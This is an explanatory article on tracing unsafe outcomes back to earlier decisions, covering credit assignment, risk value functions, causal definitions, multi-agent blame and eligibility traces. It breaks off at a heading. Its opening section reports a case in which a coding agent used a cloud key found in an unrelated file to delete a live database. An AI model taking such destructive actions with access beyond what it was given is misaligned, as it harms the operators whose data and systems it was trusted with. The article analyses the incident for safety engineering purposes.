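# Propagating blame for unsafe outcomes backward to earlier decisions

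## What it means to trace an unsafe outcome back to an earlier decision

Tracing an unsafe outcome back to an earlier decision means finding which decisions, in a sequence that ended in harm, made the harm likely. In reinforcement learning, where a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, this problem is called credit assignment. Specialists in formal verification, who prove mathematically whether a system can reach a bad condition, often start from that condition and work backward. More recently, engineers have needed to trace unsafe outcomes in agents built on large language models. These programs read files, run commands and call outside services, often for dozens of steps before anyone looks at the result.

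Harm often becomes likely at an earlier step than the one where it appears. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separates the symptom of a failure from its cause. For an agent that writes software, a symptom is an error message or a failing test. The cause is an earlier step that made the error inevitable, such as misreading a file or settling on a wrong diagnosis. The distinction matters because an operator who restarts the agent at the symptom restarts it too late, and a checker trained on symptoms recognises a failure only after it has happened.

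Ordinary programs are easier to debug than agents because they tend to stop with an error at the point where they fail. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes agents with records of 50 to 200 steps, where a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50, when many other decisions already depend on it. Some agents fail without raising any error.

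One well-known example is from April 2026, when a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small maker of software for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was working in a test copy of the system when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. It found a digital key for Railway, the company's cloud provider, in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that turned out to hold the live database. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The key gave access to everything in the customer's account, far more than the work required, and Railway's set-up process had made it easy to create such a key by default. Deletions sent through Railway's programming interface also took effect immediately, while those made through its web dashboard could be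 undone for 48 hours. Railway later recovered the data.

The harm became visible at the deletion, but it had several possible causes: the creation of an overly powerful key, the agent's decision to use a key it had found by chance, its failure to check what the volume contained, and Railway's choice to let such deletions run without delay. Credit assignment distributes responsibility only among the agent's own actions, so it treats the powerful key and the missing delay as part of the environment. An investigation that stops at the agent's actions can miss the easiest repair. Railway's repair was to apply the same 48-hour delay to every deletion made through the programming interface.

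### States, actions and violations

A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, complete enough that knowing more about the past wouldn't help predict what happens next. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state. After each action, the environment moves to a new state, sometimes at random. The agent chooses actions using a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A *run* is a recorded sequence of states, actions and observations from the start of a task to its end. A decision problem of this form is a Markov decision process.

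*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats each token, or word fragment, that a language model writes as one action. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the next state is certain because it is the old state with the new token appended. For agents that use tools, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) instead treats the model's complete response at each turn as one action. The state then includes the condition of the environment, which the agent sees only in part and which may respond unpredictably.

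The state must include everything relevant, which is a demanding requirement. For example, whether a usable backup exists affects what a deletion will do, even if the agent's transcript never mentions backups. Zhang gives a small proof that when something relevant is left out, the records can fail to show whether an action helps or hurts. Suppose a hidden coin flip determines which of two actions the agent takes, the written history is always the same, and every recorded run earns the same reward. Nobody ever observes what the other action would have earned under the same flip, so the records are equally consistent with the action helping or hurting, and reading more of them cannot settle which is true.

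A designer declares some states unsafe, and a *violation* occurs when a run enters one of them. *EigenSafe* (2025), a method for assessing robot safety, treats the first exit from the safe states as a permanent failure. Each run therefore counts as either safe or failed, and the probability that it has stayed safe cannot increase over time.

Whether a run contains a violation depends on how the designer defines the unsafe set. The PocketOS run contains one if the set includes every state in which the live database is offline, but not if it includes only states in which the data are permanently lost, since Railway recovered the data. No method of assigning blame can correct a badly chosen unsafe set, because all of them take the set as given.

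*Risk* is the probability of a later violation, given the present state and the policy the agent will follow from there. The same state can be riskier under one policy than another, just as a sharp knife on the table is riskier with a careless cook than with a careful one.

### The running example

The following invented case, loosely like the PocketOS accident, is small enough to compute by hand. An agent must clear old records from a database. In the starting state, s0, it picks a credential. If it picks a narrow credential, it cannot affect anything important, and the run ends safely. If it picks an administrator credential, which gives it access to everything, it moves to s1. There it either makes a backup, so any mistake can be undone and the run ends safely, or skips the backup and moves to s2.

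At s2 the agent either previews the deletion command or runs it immediately. Previewing leads to a safe end because it would reveal a wrong target. If the agent skips the preview, half the time the command targets only the old records and the run ends safely. The other half of the time it targets the live table, and the run enters s3, where the deletion cannot be stopped and the records are lost. State s3 is the only state in the unsafe set.

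| State | Safe choice and its probability | Other choice and its probability | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0: no credential yet | narrow credential, 0.5 | administrator credential, 0.5 (to s1) | 0.08 |
| s1: administrator access | make a backup, 0.6 | skip the backup, 0.4 (to s2) | 0.16 |
| s2: access and no backup | preview the command, 0.2 | delete, 0.8 (to s3 half the time, otherwise a safe end) | 0.40 |
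| s3: live records lost | none | none | 1 |

The failed run to explain is: administrator, skip, delete, loss.

### Value functions and working backward

The last column of the table comes from a *value function*, which gives the expected or worst future result for each state, or for each state and action. In reinforcement learning these results are usually rewards, numbers that the agent receives along the way and tries to maximize. A value function can also measure risk. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) assigns a cost of 1 to unsafe states and 0 to all others, and ends the run at the first unsafe state. Each run's total cost is therefore 0 or 1, and the average over runs is the fraction that contain a violation, so the expected cost is the probability of a violation.

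What makes value functions useful for looking backward is the *Bellman equation*, which defines the value of a state through the values of the states that follow it. For risk it takes this form:

- risk(s) = 1 if s is unsafe, and 0 if s is a safe end;
- otherwise, risk(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) × Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) × risk(s′).

π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The formula multiplies the risk of each possible next state by the chance of getting there, then adds the results. *Safe Dynamic Programming* (2021) defines the same quantity as the probability of reaching a forbidden set before reaching a target set. In the example, this is the probability of reaching s3 before a safe end.

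The calculation starts at the end of the task, where the answers are known.

- At s3 the loss has happened, so the risk is 1.
- At s2 the agent previews with probability 0.2, which adds nothing, and deletes with probability 0.8, which leads to loss half the time: 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.40.
- At s1 the agent reaches s2 only by skipping the backup: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.16.
- At s0 it reaches s1 only by picking the administrator credential: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08.

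Multiplying forward along the only path to the loss gives the same risk at the start, 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08. Working backward saves no effort in a problem this small, but in a larger one, where many paths run through the same state, it handles that state once instead of once for every path. It also gives the risk at every state in between, which is needed to assign blame. *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming* (2022) applies the same backward recursion to the probability that a system stays safe over a fixed number of steps.

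The four values are specific to this policy. If the agent always previewed the command, the risk at s0, s1 and s2 would drop to zero. If it always deleted without previewing, the risk would rise to 0.50 at s2, 0.20 at s1 and 0.10 at s0, even with the same credentials and backups. The danger of picking the administrator credential therefore depends on what the agent tends to do two steps later, so blaming the credential is partly a claim about that later behavior.

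A value function can also record whether an unsafe outcome is possible instead of how probable it is. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary bellman operator* (2024) assigns a value of 1 to any state and action from which the policy has any chance of reaching an unsafe state. Its version of the Bellman equation is a logical "or", in which a choice is unsafe if the present state is unsafe or if the choice leads to an unsafe state later. In the running example, all four states get 1 under the agent's policy, because a loss is possible from each of them. If the agent instead makes the safest choice from each state onward, s0, s1 and s2 all get 0. Neither set of values distinguishes s0 from s2, while the probabilities 0.08 and 0.40 do. The coarser values may still be the relevant ones for a designer who must exclude violations altogether.

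### Discounting and the credit assignment problem

In training, an agent usually does not know the risk of each state. It has runs, and a penalty at the end of the bad ones. The standard way to carry such a signal back to earlier actions is to add up the rewards that follow each action, shrinking those that come later:

G = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

In this formula, r₁ is the reward that comes directly after the action, r₂ is the next reward, and the *discount factor* γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. If the penalty for entering s3 is −1 and the discount factor is 0.9, then in the failed run "delete" receives −1, "skip" receives −0.9 and "administrator" receives −0.81.

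These numbers depend only on how far each action is from the loss. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) argues that discounting in general assumes actions near the outcome matter more, whatever they contributed, and that the signal for a distant but important decision may become too weak to recover. Over the 43 steps between step 7 and step 50 in the illustration by Huo and colleagues, a discount factor of 0.9 leaves about one percent of the penalty, while a factor of 0.99 leaves about 65 percent. The problem therefore depends heavily on a setting that designers often choose for mathematical convenience.

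Dropping the discount does not solve the problem. According to Yang and colleagues, developers who train language models commonly set the discount factor to 1, since every response has a finite length, and the reward typically arrives only at the end. Each action in a run then receives the same total, so "administrator", "skip" and "delete" in the example would each get −1. Zhang points out that in longer tasks, a single wrong tool call at turn 3 draws the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. In one set-up he cites, agents repairing software averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task, all scored by a single number at the end.

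The *temporal credit assignment* problem is deciding which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a later result. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky raised it in 1961, observing that each final success involves a vast number of internal decisions. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues collected later definitions in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They found that researchers agree on the informal question, roughly how much a past action contributed to an outcome, but not on how to quantify that contribution.

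An action can be optimal and still deserve no credit for the outcome. One illustration is a small decision problem in which the first action alone determines the result. After a good first action, every later action is optimal because all of them lead to the reward, but none of them contributes to it.

The running example is harder to judge because no single action determines the result. Choosing the other action at s0, s1 or s2 would have ended the run safely, so "administrator", "skip" and "delete" were all necessary for the loss. They were not sufficient even together, because the same three actions end safely half the time. How much blame each action should carry depends on what we compare it with, and methods differ in the comparison they use.

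Pignatelli and colleagues also describe a trade-off found throughout the subject. A measure of what an action caused is reliable and stays valid when the task changes, but it is hard to learn from recorded experience alone. An expected value is much easier to learn, but it captures little more than which actions and outcomes occur together, and it is more likely to become inaccurate when the environment changes.

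### Three reasons to assign blame

People trace harm back to earlier decisions for at least three purposes: to discourage an action in training, to keep a system out of dangerous states, and to explain one past run. Each purpose requires different evidence, and a method that works well for one can be nearly useless for another.

Discouraging an action in training means changing the policy so that the agent picks the action less often. Crude blame can be good enough for this, because training uses many runs. Every action in a failed run gets the full penalty of −1, and every action in a safe run gets 0. Training then averages each action's scores across runs. In the example, "delete" averages −0.5, "skip" −0.40 and "administrator" −0.16, while a safe choice such as "make a backup" averages 0, since no loss ever follows it. The averages recover the probability of loss after each action, which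 no single run can show. This method needs many runs, including enough violations to learn from, and it needs more as tasks get longer and violations rarer. Eligibility traces, which are fading records of recently visited states or actions, reduce the number of runs needed by passing a penalty back along the run as soon as it arrives. Process supervision, which trains with feedback on each step, avoids relying on the final outcome alone.

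Keeping a system out of dangerous states requires assessing the risk before the agent acts, possibly in a state that appears in no failed run so far. An average over past accidents helps little there unless some method generalises it to new situations. Safety critics are learned functions that estimate the risk of each action in each state. Other value functions identify dead ends, from which the bad outcome follows whatever the agent does, or measure how close a system must come to the unsafe set even under the best possible control. Formal verification works backward through an explicit model of the system and can give guarantees if the model is correct. A risk estimate that is too low lets a violation through, and one that is too high blocks harmless work. In the example, a rule that stops the agent whenever the risk reaches 0.10 would interrupt it at s1, although 84 percent of runs that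 reach s1 end safely.

Explaining one past run requires looking at the specific actions taken in it, rather than at an average over possible runs. A value of 0.08 at s0 means that the loss was unlikely at the outset, but it doesn't show which action to blame. One way to look for that action is to read the transcript or have a language model judge it. Another is to run the agent again from intermediate points of the recorded run. Shen and colleagues do this to estimate what they call the prefix value, the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from a given point. If success in the example means ending without a loss, the prefix value is one minus the risk.

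Which decision gets the blame can depend on the test an investigator applies. Huo and colleagues ask when a failure became inevitable. In the example, that happens only when the deletion hits the live table, because the agent could still have taken a safe option until then. An investigator who asks instead when the loss became more likely finds that every step raised its probability, starting with the credential, which raised it from 0.08 to 0.16. The next two steps raised it to 0.40 and then to 1.

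## Choosing what each decision is compared with

Blaming an action for a loss implies that an alternative would have gone better, so the blame depends on which alternative the action is compared with. In the failed run from the example, the agent chose administrator, skip and delete, and the run ended in a loss. Compared with the agent's usual behaviour, skipping the backup was its worst choice. Compared with the best it could still have done at each step, deleting was its only mistake. If we instead ask whether the loss would have happened without each action, all three choices are equally causes.

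### The agent's usual behaviour

The simplest calculation subtracts the risk before each step from the risk after it. That gives 0.08 for the credential, 0.24 for skipping the backup and 0.60 for deleting, so deleting looks worst by far.

The last figure, however, combines the effect of a decision with the effect of chance. After the agent sends the deletion command, but before the command reaches a target, the risk is 0.50. Choosing to delete therefore raised the risk by only 0.10, from 0.40 to 0.50, and bad luck with the target added the other 0.50. When luck is excluded, skipping the backup is the choice that raised the risk most in this run.

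Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, give the general rule. They start from the *advantage* of an action, which is the expected result after taking it minus the expected result of the state in which the agent took it. They then imagine chance as a second player, called nature, which picks the next state after each action, and they calculate an advantage for nature's moves too. Without discounting, the result of any run is

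result = V(s₀) + Σ A(sₜ, aₜ) + Σ B(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

where V(s₀) is the average result from the starting state, A is the effect of each of the agent's actions (skill) and B is the effect of each of nature's moves (luck). If a loss counts as 1, the failed run comes to

1 = 0.08 + (0.08 + 0.24 + 0.10) + 0.50.

If the command had affected only the old records, the luck term would have been −0.50 and the total 0, but the scores for the three choices would have been the same. A near miss therefore counts against the agent's choices as much as an accident does, which is useful when accidents are rare.

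The split requires knowing what else could have happened after the same action, which one recorded run doesn't show. Pan and Schölkopf train a separate model to learn which next states are possible and how likely they are. With agents built on language models, investigators can instead measure rises in risk by rerunning the agent from successive steps.

A less obvious drawback of this comparison is that an unsafe action gets less blame the more often the agent takes it. This happens because the advantages in each state average to zero under the agent's own policy. At s2 the agent deletes 80 percent of the time, so the risk of 0.40 there already includes most of the danger of deleting. If it always deleted, the risk at s2 would be 0.50 and choosing to delete would add nothing, while the score for skipping the backup would rise to 0.30. This need not harm training, because previewing would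 score −0.50 if the agent ever tried it. But it is an odd way to explain what went wrong in one run, since an action the agent always takes gets no blame.

### The best the agent could still do

One way around this is to consider what the best possible behaviour could still achieve, whatever the agent usually does. *A Dynamical View of the Question of Why* (Fatemi and Gowda, 2024) defines the *grit* of an event as the lowest probability of that event that any behaviour by the agent could achieve from then on. In the example, the grit of the loss is 0 at s0, s1 and s2, because the agent can always preview the command. Sending the deletion is the only decision that raises the grit, to 0.50, and it then rises to 1 when the command hits the live table.

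Fatemi and Gowda start from the philosopher David Lewis's idea that an effect depends on a cause if its chance is much greater with the cause than without it. When an agent still has choices to make, that chance depends on what it chooses. They argue that a real cause should make the effect more likely even if the agent does everything it can to prevent the effect, so they use the minimum chance over the agent's possible choices. On their definition, a cause must end before the effect begins and must raise the expected grit, which must not fall back to its old level before the effect occurs. The cause's own contribution to the rise must be positive and outweigh anything that lowers expected grit.

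They also prove that an agent can learn grit as an ordinary value function. If the designer sets a reward of −1 for the event and 0 for everything else, without discounting, the best achievable value is the negative of the grit.

The weakness here is the opposite of the previous one. Skipping the backup gets no blame because a perfectly careful agent would have previewed the command afterwards, but the actual agent does so only one time in five. A designer who discouraged only the actions that raise grit would be relying on a precaution the agent usually doesn't take.

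### Whether the harm would have happened anyway

Lawyers use the *but-for test*, under which an act is a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. All three of the agent's choices pass, since each was necessary for the loss.

| Step in the failed run | Rise in risk under the agent's usual behaviour | Rise in risk under the best later behaviour | But-for cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
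| Choose the administrator credential | 0.08 | 0 | yes |
| Skip the backup | 0.24 | 0 | yes |
| Choose to delete | 0.10 | 0.50 | yes |
| Command hits the live table (chance) | 0.50 | 0.50 | yes, but not a choice |

The test is good at finding possible repairs but poor at ranking them. It is also less reliable when the alternative action has an uncertain result. Suppose the agent could have used a second deletion script that also hits the live table half the time. That script would have hit the table in this run too if both scripts read the same faulty setting, but it might not have if they fail independently. Records of runs that each use one script are consistent with both possibilities. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) point out in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that different causal models can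 reproduce the same probabilities and still disagree about what would have happened. In their experiments they choose a class of models that rules out one kind of implausible answer, so their findings about causes depend partly on that choice.

### Competing causes

The but-for test gives the wrong answer when a second cause would have produced the same outcome without the first. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, uses a standard example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw fails the test even though it caused the break.

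Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's answer, first published in 2001, describes the situation as a set of variables linked by equations. In the 2015 version, an event is an *actual cause* of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- The event and the outcome both happened.
- Changing the event would have prevented the outcome, if some of the other variables stayed at the values they actually had.
- The cause contains nothing superfluous.

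Suzy's throw is a cause of the bottle breaking because, if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit it, the bottle survives without her throw. The same reasoning applies to software. If an agent deletes a table a minute before a scheduled job was due to delete it, the agent's action is not a cause under the but-for test, because the table would have been deleted anyway. It is a cause under the Halpern-Pearl definition, because the job in fact deleted nothing, and with that fact held fixed, the table survives if the agent leaves it alone.

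Halpern proves that any single event that passes the but-for test is also a cause under all three versions of the definition, so the three choices in the running example remain causes. The versions differ when causes overlap. In one of his examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a cause. If 50 is enough, each company is a cause under the older versions, but only the two together are a cause under the 2015 version. If it takes 80, only A is a cause under the 2015 version, although Halpern notes that the aim in law is typically to hold B partly to blame as well.

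Halpern doesn't claim to have found the right definition, and says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is right. Some counterexamples seem to need more than equations, and in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) he had already added a theory of defaults, meaning assumptions about what normally happens, so that far-fetched alternatives need not count. Computation is another obstacle, because deciding whether a single event is a cause under the 2015 version is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast on every large model.

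### Degrees of responsibility

An event either is an actual cause of an outcome or is not. In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Chockler and Halpern add a *degree of responsibility*, which is 0 for an event that is not a cause and 1/(k + 1) for a cause, where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that event alone. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote is decisive, so k is 0 and each supporter has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one supporter's vote was decisive, so each supporter has responsibility 1/6.

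In the running example, changing any one of the three choices would have prevented the harm, so each has responsibility 1. The measure depends on how many other causes would have been enough for the harm, not on how likely the harm was. If two faulty commands had hit the live table at the same moment, each would have responsibility 1/2.

Some evidence suggests that people reason in a similar way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 survey, describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game. Chockler and Halpern's model predicted participants' responsibility judgments more accurately than either a simple counterfactual model or a model based on how far each player's answer was from the correct one.

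### Causes that raise the probability of harm

A gentler version of the but-for test asks whether the harm would have been less likely without the cause. Baier, Piribauer and Ziemek (2022), in *Foundations of Probability-Raising Causality in Markov Decision Processes*, turn this into a definition for decision problems like the running example. Their causes are sets of states that the system enters before the harm. A set C is a *probability-raising cause* if

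Pr(harm | the run enters C) > Pr(harm)

under every policy that has any chance of entering C. In the *strict* form, each state in C must satisfy the inequality separately. In the *global* form, C only has to satisfy it as a whole. In one of their examples the overall probability of harm is 1/2, one state leads to harm for certain and another leads to it a quarter of the time. Together they raise the probability to 5/8, so the pair is a global cause, although the second state on its own lowers it.

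The definition is very demanding because the inequality must hold under every policy. In the running example, neither s1 nor s2 qualifies as a cause. A policy that always heads for s2 makes the two sides of the inequality equal, and one that always previews the command makes both sides zero. If the inequality had to hold only under the agent's own policy, both states would qualify, because each is riskier than the start. A state can be a cause under every policy only if no policy is certain to enter it and no later behaviour removes the danger.

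Several causes may satisfy the definition, so Baier and colleagues also measure their quality. *Recall* is the share of harmful runs that pass through the cause, *precision* is the probability that harm follows it, and the *f-score* is the harmonic mean of the two. Under the example's policy, every loss passes through both s1 and s2, so both have a recall of 1. Their precisions are 0.16 and 0.40, which gives f-scores of about 0.28 and 0.57. The f-score is higher for s2 because a loss is more likely to follow it. For the same reason, states close to the harm tend to have higher f-scores, but by then it may be too late to intervene.

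Checking whether a given set is a strict cause takes polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the model. The global check is harder. Baier, Funke and colleagues (2022), in *On probability-raising causality in Markov decision processes*, first showed that it needs at most polynomial memory. The extended paper improved this to coNP, the class of problems where a "no" answer has a short proof. With a fixed policy, both checks take polynomial time. Finding the strict cause with the best recall is also fast, but finding the global cause with the best recall is NP-hard even with a fixed policy.

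### Dividing blame among several agents

Now suppose that three agents share the work in the running example: one picks the credential, one decides about the backup and one runs the deletion. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, study this kind of problem. They measure how far a team's average result falls short of the best possible one, then divide the shortfall among its members. Here the best possible risk is 0 and the actual risk is 0.08, so there is 0.08 to divide. Any of the three agents could have removed all of it alone. The five methods they compare give these results:

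| Method | How it works | Blame per agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | what each agent could gain by improving alone | 0.080 | 0.240 |
| Shapley value | average gain from an agent's improvement, over all orders in which the agents could improve | 0.027 | 0.080 |
| Banzhaf index | the same gain, averaged over all groups of other agents | 0.020 | 0.060 |
| Max-efficient rationality | as much blame as possible, but no group gets more than it could have gained | not unique | 0.080 |
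| Average participation | each group's possible gain, split equally among the members who matter, then averaged over groups | 0.027 | 0.080 |

Marginal contribution assigns three times as much blame as there is shortfall. With harder coordination, it assigns too little. In a simulation with four agents, where at least two had to change together to improve anything, it assigned no blame to any of them.

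The Shapley value, which specialists in formal verification also use to rate the states of a system, always distributes exactly the right total. But it can punish improvement, and Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. No method can satisfy all four of these requirements:

- The blame adds up to the whole shortfall.
- Agents who contribute equally get equal blame.
- An agent who makes no difference gets none.
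- An agent never gets more blame for switching to a policy that does at least as well while the others stay the same.

A small game in their proof shows the conflict. Two agents each pick 0, 1 or 2. They earn nothing if both pick 0, and they earn 2 if one picks 0 and the other 2, or if both pick 2. Every other pair earns 0.9. If both pick 0, they fall short by 2, and either could have fixed this alone by picking 2, so each gets blame of 1. If the first agent switches to 1, their earnings rise to 0.9 and the shortfall drops to 1.1. The second agent can no longer change the result, because every pair containing a 1 earns 0.9. Its blame drops to zero, so the first agent's blame must rise from 1 to 1.1, even though its switch improved the result.

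Average participation is their compromise. It never distributes more blame than the shortfall, but it often distributes less. It also rewards improvement only while the set of agents who matter stays the same. They conclude that no single method is best. If the goal is to motivate agents to improve, the fourth requirement seems the hardest to give up.

### Agents that react to one another

Those methods measure average performance. The 2022 paper by the same researchers examines single runs, where the usual definitions fail if one action changes what an agent does next.

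In one example, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and always takes the second if the water is not yet poisoned. He poisons it the first time, and the victim dies. If only the first action were changed, the victim would still die, because the assassin would poison the water later. The but-for test therefore assigns blame to a strange combination of actions, poisoning the water the first time and *not* poisoning it the second. A software agent that searches for another key whenever the system refuses its first one creates the same difficulty.

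The Halpern-Pearl definition handles that case but fails on another. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and an assassin who sees him do it poisons the wine instead. The definition counts the bodyguard's action as a cause of death, because putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim if the poison had stayed there. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water.

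Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition that fixes both faults. An action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information at that point in the imagined alternative. Later actions for which the agent would have had different information become background conditions. The cause and its background conditions together must also contain nothing unnecessary. Under this definition, the first poisoning is a cause of death in the first story, and the bodyguard is not a cause in the second.

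They also adjust the degree of responsibility. On Chockler and Halpern's scale, the assassin's responsibility falls from 1 to 1/2 merely because he would have tried again. The new measure keeps it at 1, so being persistent doesn't reduce an agent's responsibility.

These faults were common in the card game used as a test. In most runs where a team of two agents took 12 actions, the Halpern-Pearl definition wrongly included at least two of those actions in causes, and the but-for test wrongly included at least three. Correcting the errors changed the agents' responsibilities by as much as 50 to 112 percent in total, depending on the measure. However, the method requires knowledge of the agents' policies and every chance event, and it searches through all alternative actions, which would be impractical for long runs.

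### What the agent knew

Everything so far concerns causal responsibility, which doesn't depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern define an agent's *degree of blame* as the responsibility it should have expected its action to carry, given what it believed beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle holds a live bullet. The man with that rifle has responsibility 1 and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks the bullet is equally likely to be in any of the ten rifles, each has blame of 1/10.

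Suppose the agent in the running example knows all the probabilities, including those of its own choices. Its blame is 0.16 for the administrator credential, 0.40 for skipping the backup and 0.50 for deleting. Each figure is the probability of loss after that choice, which training also recovers by averaging penalties over many runs. If the agent is instead certain that a nightly backup exists, its blame is zero for all three choices, although its causal responsibility is still 1.

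Whether such a belief excuses anyone depends on the standard used to judge them. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. His blame is zero if he is judged by what he knew, but high if he is judged by what he should have known and checked. The PocketOS agent didn't check what the storage volume contained, so its blame depends on the same choice of standard.

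Moral judgment also seems to require considering an agent's intentions and the other options it had, both of which Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out. Rules can matter too, whatever the consequences. In the 2021 paper, Triantafyllou and colleagues describe a crash in which one driver ran a stop sign but could not have prevented the collision, while the other obeyed the law but could probably have avoided it by speeding. A standard based only on outcomes puts more blame on the driver who obeyed the law. A rule against using credentials that the operator hasn't supplied would put the PocketOS agent at fault as soon as it used the key, even if the volume had turned out to be empty.

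## Passing a penalty back along a recorded run with eligibility traces

Comparing a decision with its alternatives usually requires a risk for every state, which an agent in training has to estimate from its own runs. It could wait for each run to end and count how often a loss followed each state. Temporal-difference learning, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton introduced in 1988, instead corrects the estimates during the run by comparing each one with the estimate at the next step. Eligibility traces let one unexpected outcome, such as a loss, correct many earlier estimates at once.

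### The algorithm

Let V(s) be the current estimate of the risk in state s, and let c be the cost of a step. In the running example, the agent pays a cost of 1 when a run ends in s3, and 0 on every other step. When the agent moves from s to s′, the *temporal-difference error* is

δ = c + γ V(s′) − V(s)

where γ is the discount factor. A positive error means that the old estimate now looks too low. If the estimates are already correct and the agent skips the backup, the risk goes from 0.16 to 0.40 and the error is 0.24, the same rise in risk that served earlier as a score for that decision.

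The simplest method, TD(0), corrects only the state that the agent has just left. TD(λ) also corrects earlier states, each in proportion to its eligibility trace e(s), a number that jumps when the agent visits the state and then fades. Van Hasselt, Madjiheurem and colleagues (2020), in *Expected Eligibility Traces*, give the general form. For a table with one estimate per state, all traces start the run at zero and each step has four parts:

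1. The agent visits state s, acts, pays the cost c and arrives in s′.
2. Every trace shrinks by the factor γλ, and the trace of s then grows by 1.
3. The algorithm computes the error δ.
4. Every state x changes in proportion to its trace: V(x) ← V(x) + α δ e(x).

The step size α limits how far one error can move an estimate. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how fast the traces fade. If a neural network replaces the table, each weight has its own trace, which records how strongly that weight influenced recent estimates.

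This example reuses the failed run (administrator, skip, delete, loss), with all estimates starting at zero, no discounting, λ = 0.5 and α = 0.1. The first three steps build up the traces but change no estimates, because all costs and estimates are still zero. The penalty then produces an error of 1.

| State | Trace (λ = 0.5) | Change with λ = 0.5 | Change with λ = 0 | Change with λ = 1 | True risk |
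|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| s2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| s1 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| s0 | 0.125 | 0.0125 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

With λ = 0, failed runs would carry the signal back one state at a time. The second failure would raise the estimate at s2, the third at s1, and the fourth at s0, where the increase would be only 0.0001. Since 8 percent of runs fail, four failures take about 50 runs on average. Near misses can also carry the signal back. Once the estimate at s2 is above zero, any run that passes from s1 to s2 raises the estimate at s1, even if the run ends safely.

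### Recency and cause

The changes in the table depend only on timing, although they happen to fall in the same order as the true risks. Suppose the agent always lists the database's tables between skipping the backup and reaching s2. Listing them affects nothing. The extra state now gets the change of 0.025 that s1 had before, and the changes at s1 and s0 halve to 0.0125 and 0.00625. The harmless step gets more of the blame than the decision to skip the backup, only because it came later.

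Further runs, including safe ones, correct this. Suppose that after the original failed run the agent picks the administrator credential again but makes a backup. The run ends safely from s1, where the estimate was 0.025, so the error is −0.025 and the estimate falls to 0.0225. Over many runs, such decreases balance the increases from losses. If every state has its own table entry and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, the estimates converge to the true risks for any value of λ. The estimated risk after listing the tables is then 0.40, the same as at s2, so the harmless step adds nothing to the risk, and the skipped backup again accounts for a rise of 0.24.

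The correction depends on states recurring, so a trace is a poor tool for explaining a single accident. The problem is worse for agents built on language models, because a state that includes the whole text so far almost never occurs twice. If a table stores a separate value for each state, the values from one run will rarely be of use in the next. A neural network can still combine evidence from different runs if it treats similar states alike.

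### The same update as an average of forecasts

Looking forward from each state gives the same numbers. An *n-step return* adds up the costs of the next n steps, then adds the estimate for the state reached at that point. TD(λ) amounts to taking a weighted average of these returns, where the n-step return has a weight of (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹ and the complete outcome has the remaining weight. From s0 in the failed run, the one-, two- and three-step returns are all zero. The complete outcome is 1 and has a weight of 0.5³ = 0.125. Multiplying this by the step size gives 0.0125, as in the table.

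*Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramesh, Young and colleagues, 2024) proves that the two views produce exactly the same total change by the end of a run if each state has its own table entry and no run visits a state twice. The proof is for a λ that varies from step to step, but the same algebra works for a constant λ. If an agent retries a failed command and returns to an earlier state, the estimates change partway through the run and the match is only approximate. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that both views still converge to the same solution.

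The choice between forward averaging and eligibility traces is mostly practical. Traces can update the estimates while the agent is still working, but forward averaging has to wait for the run to end, which isn't a problem for recorded runs.

### Choosing λ

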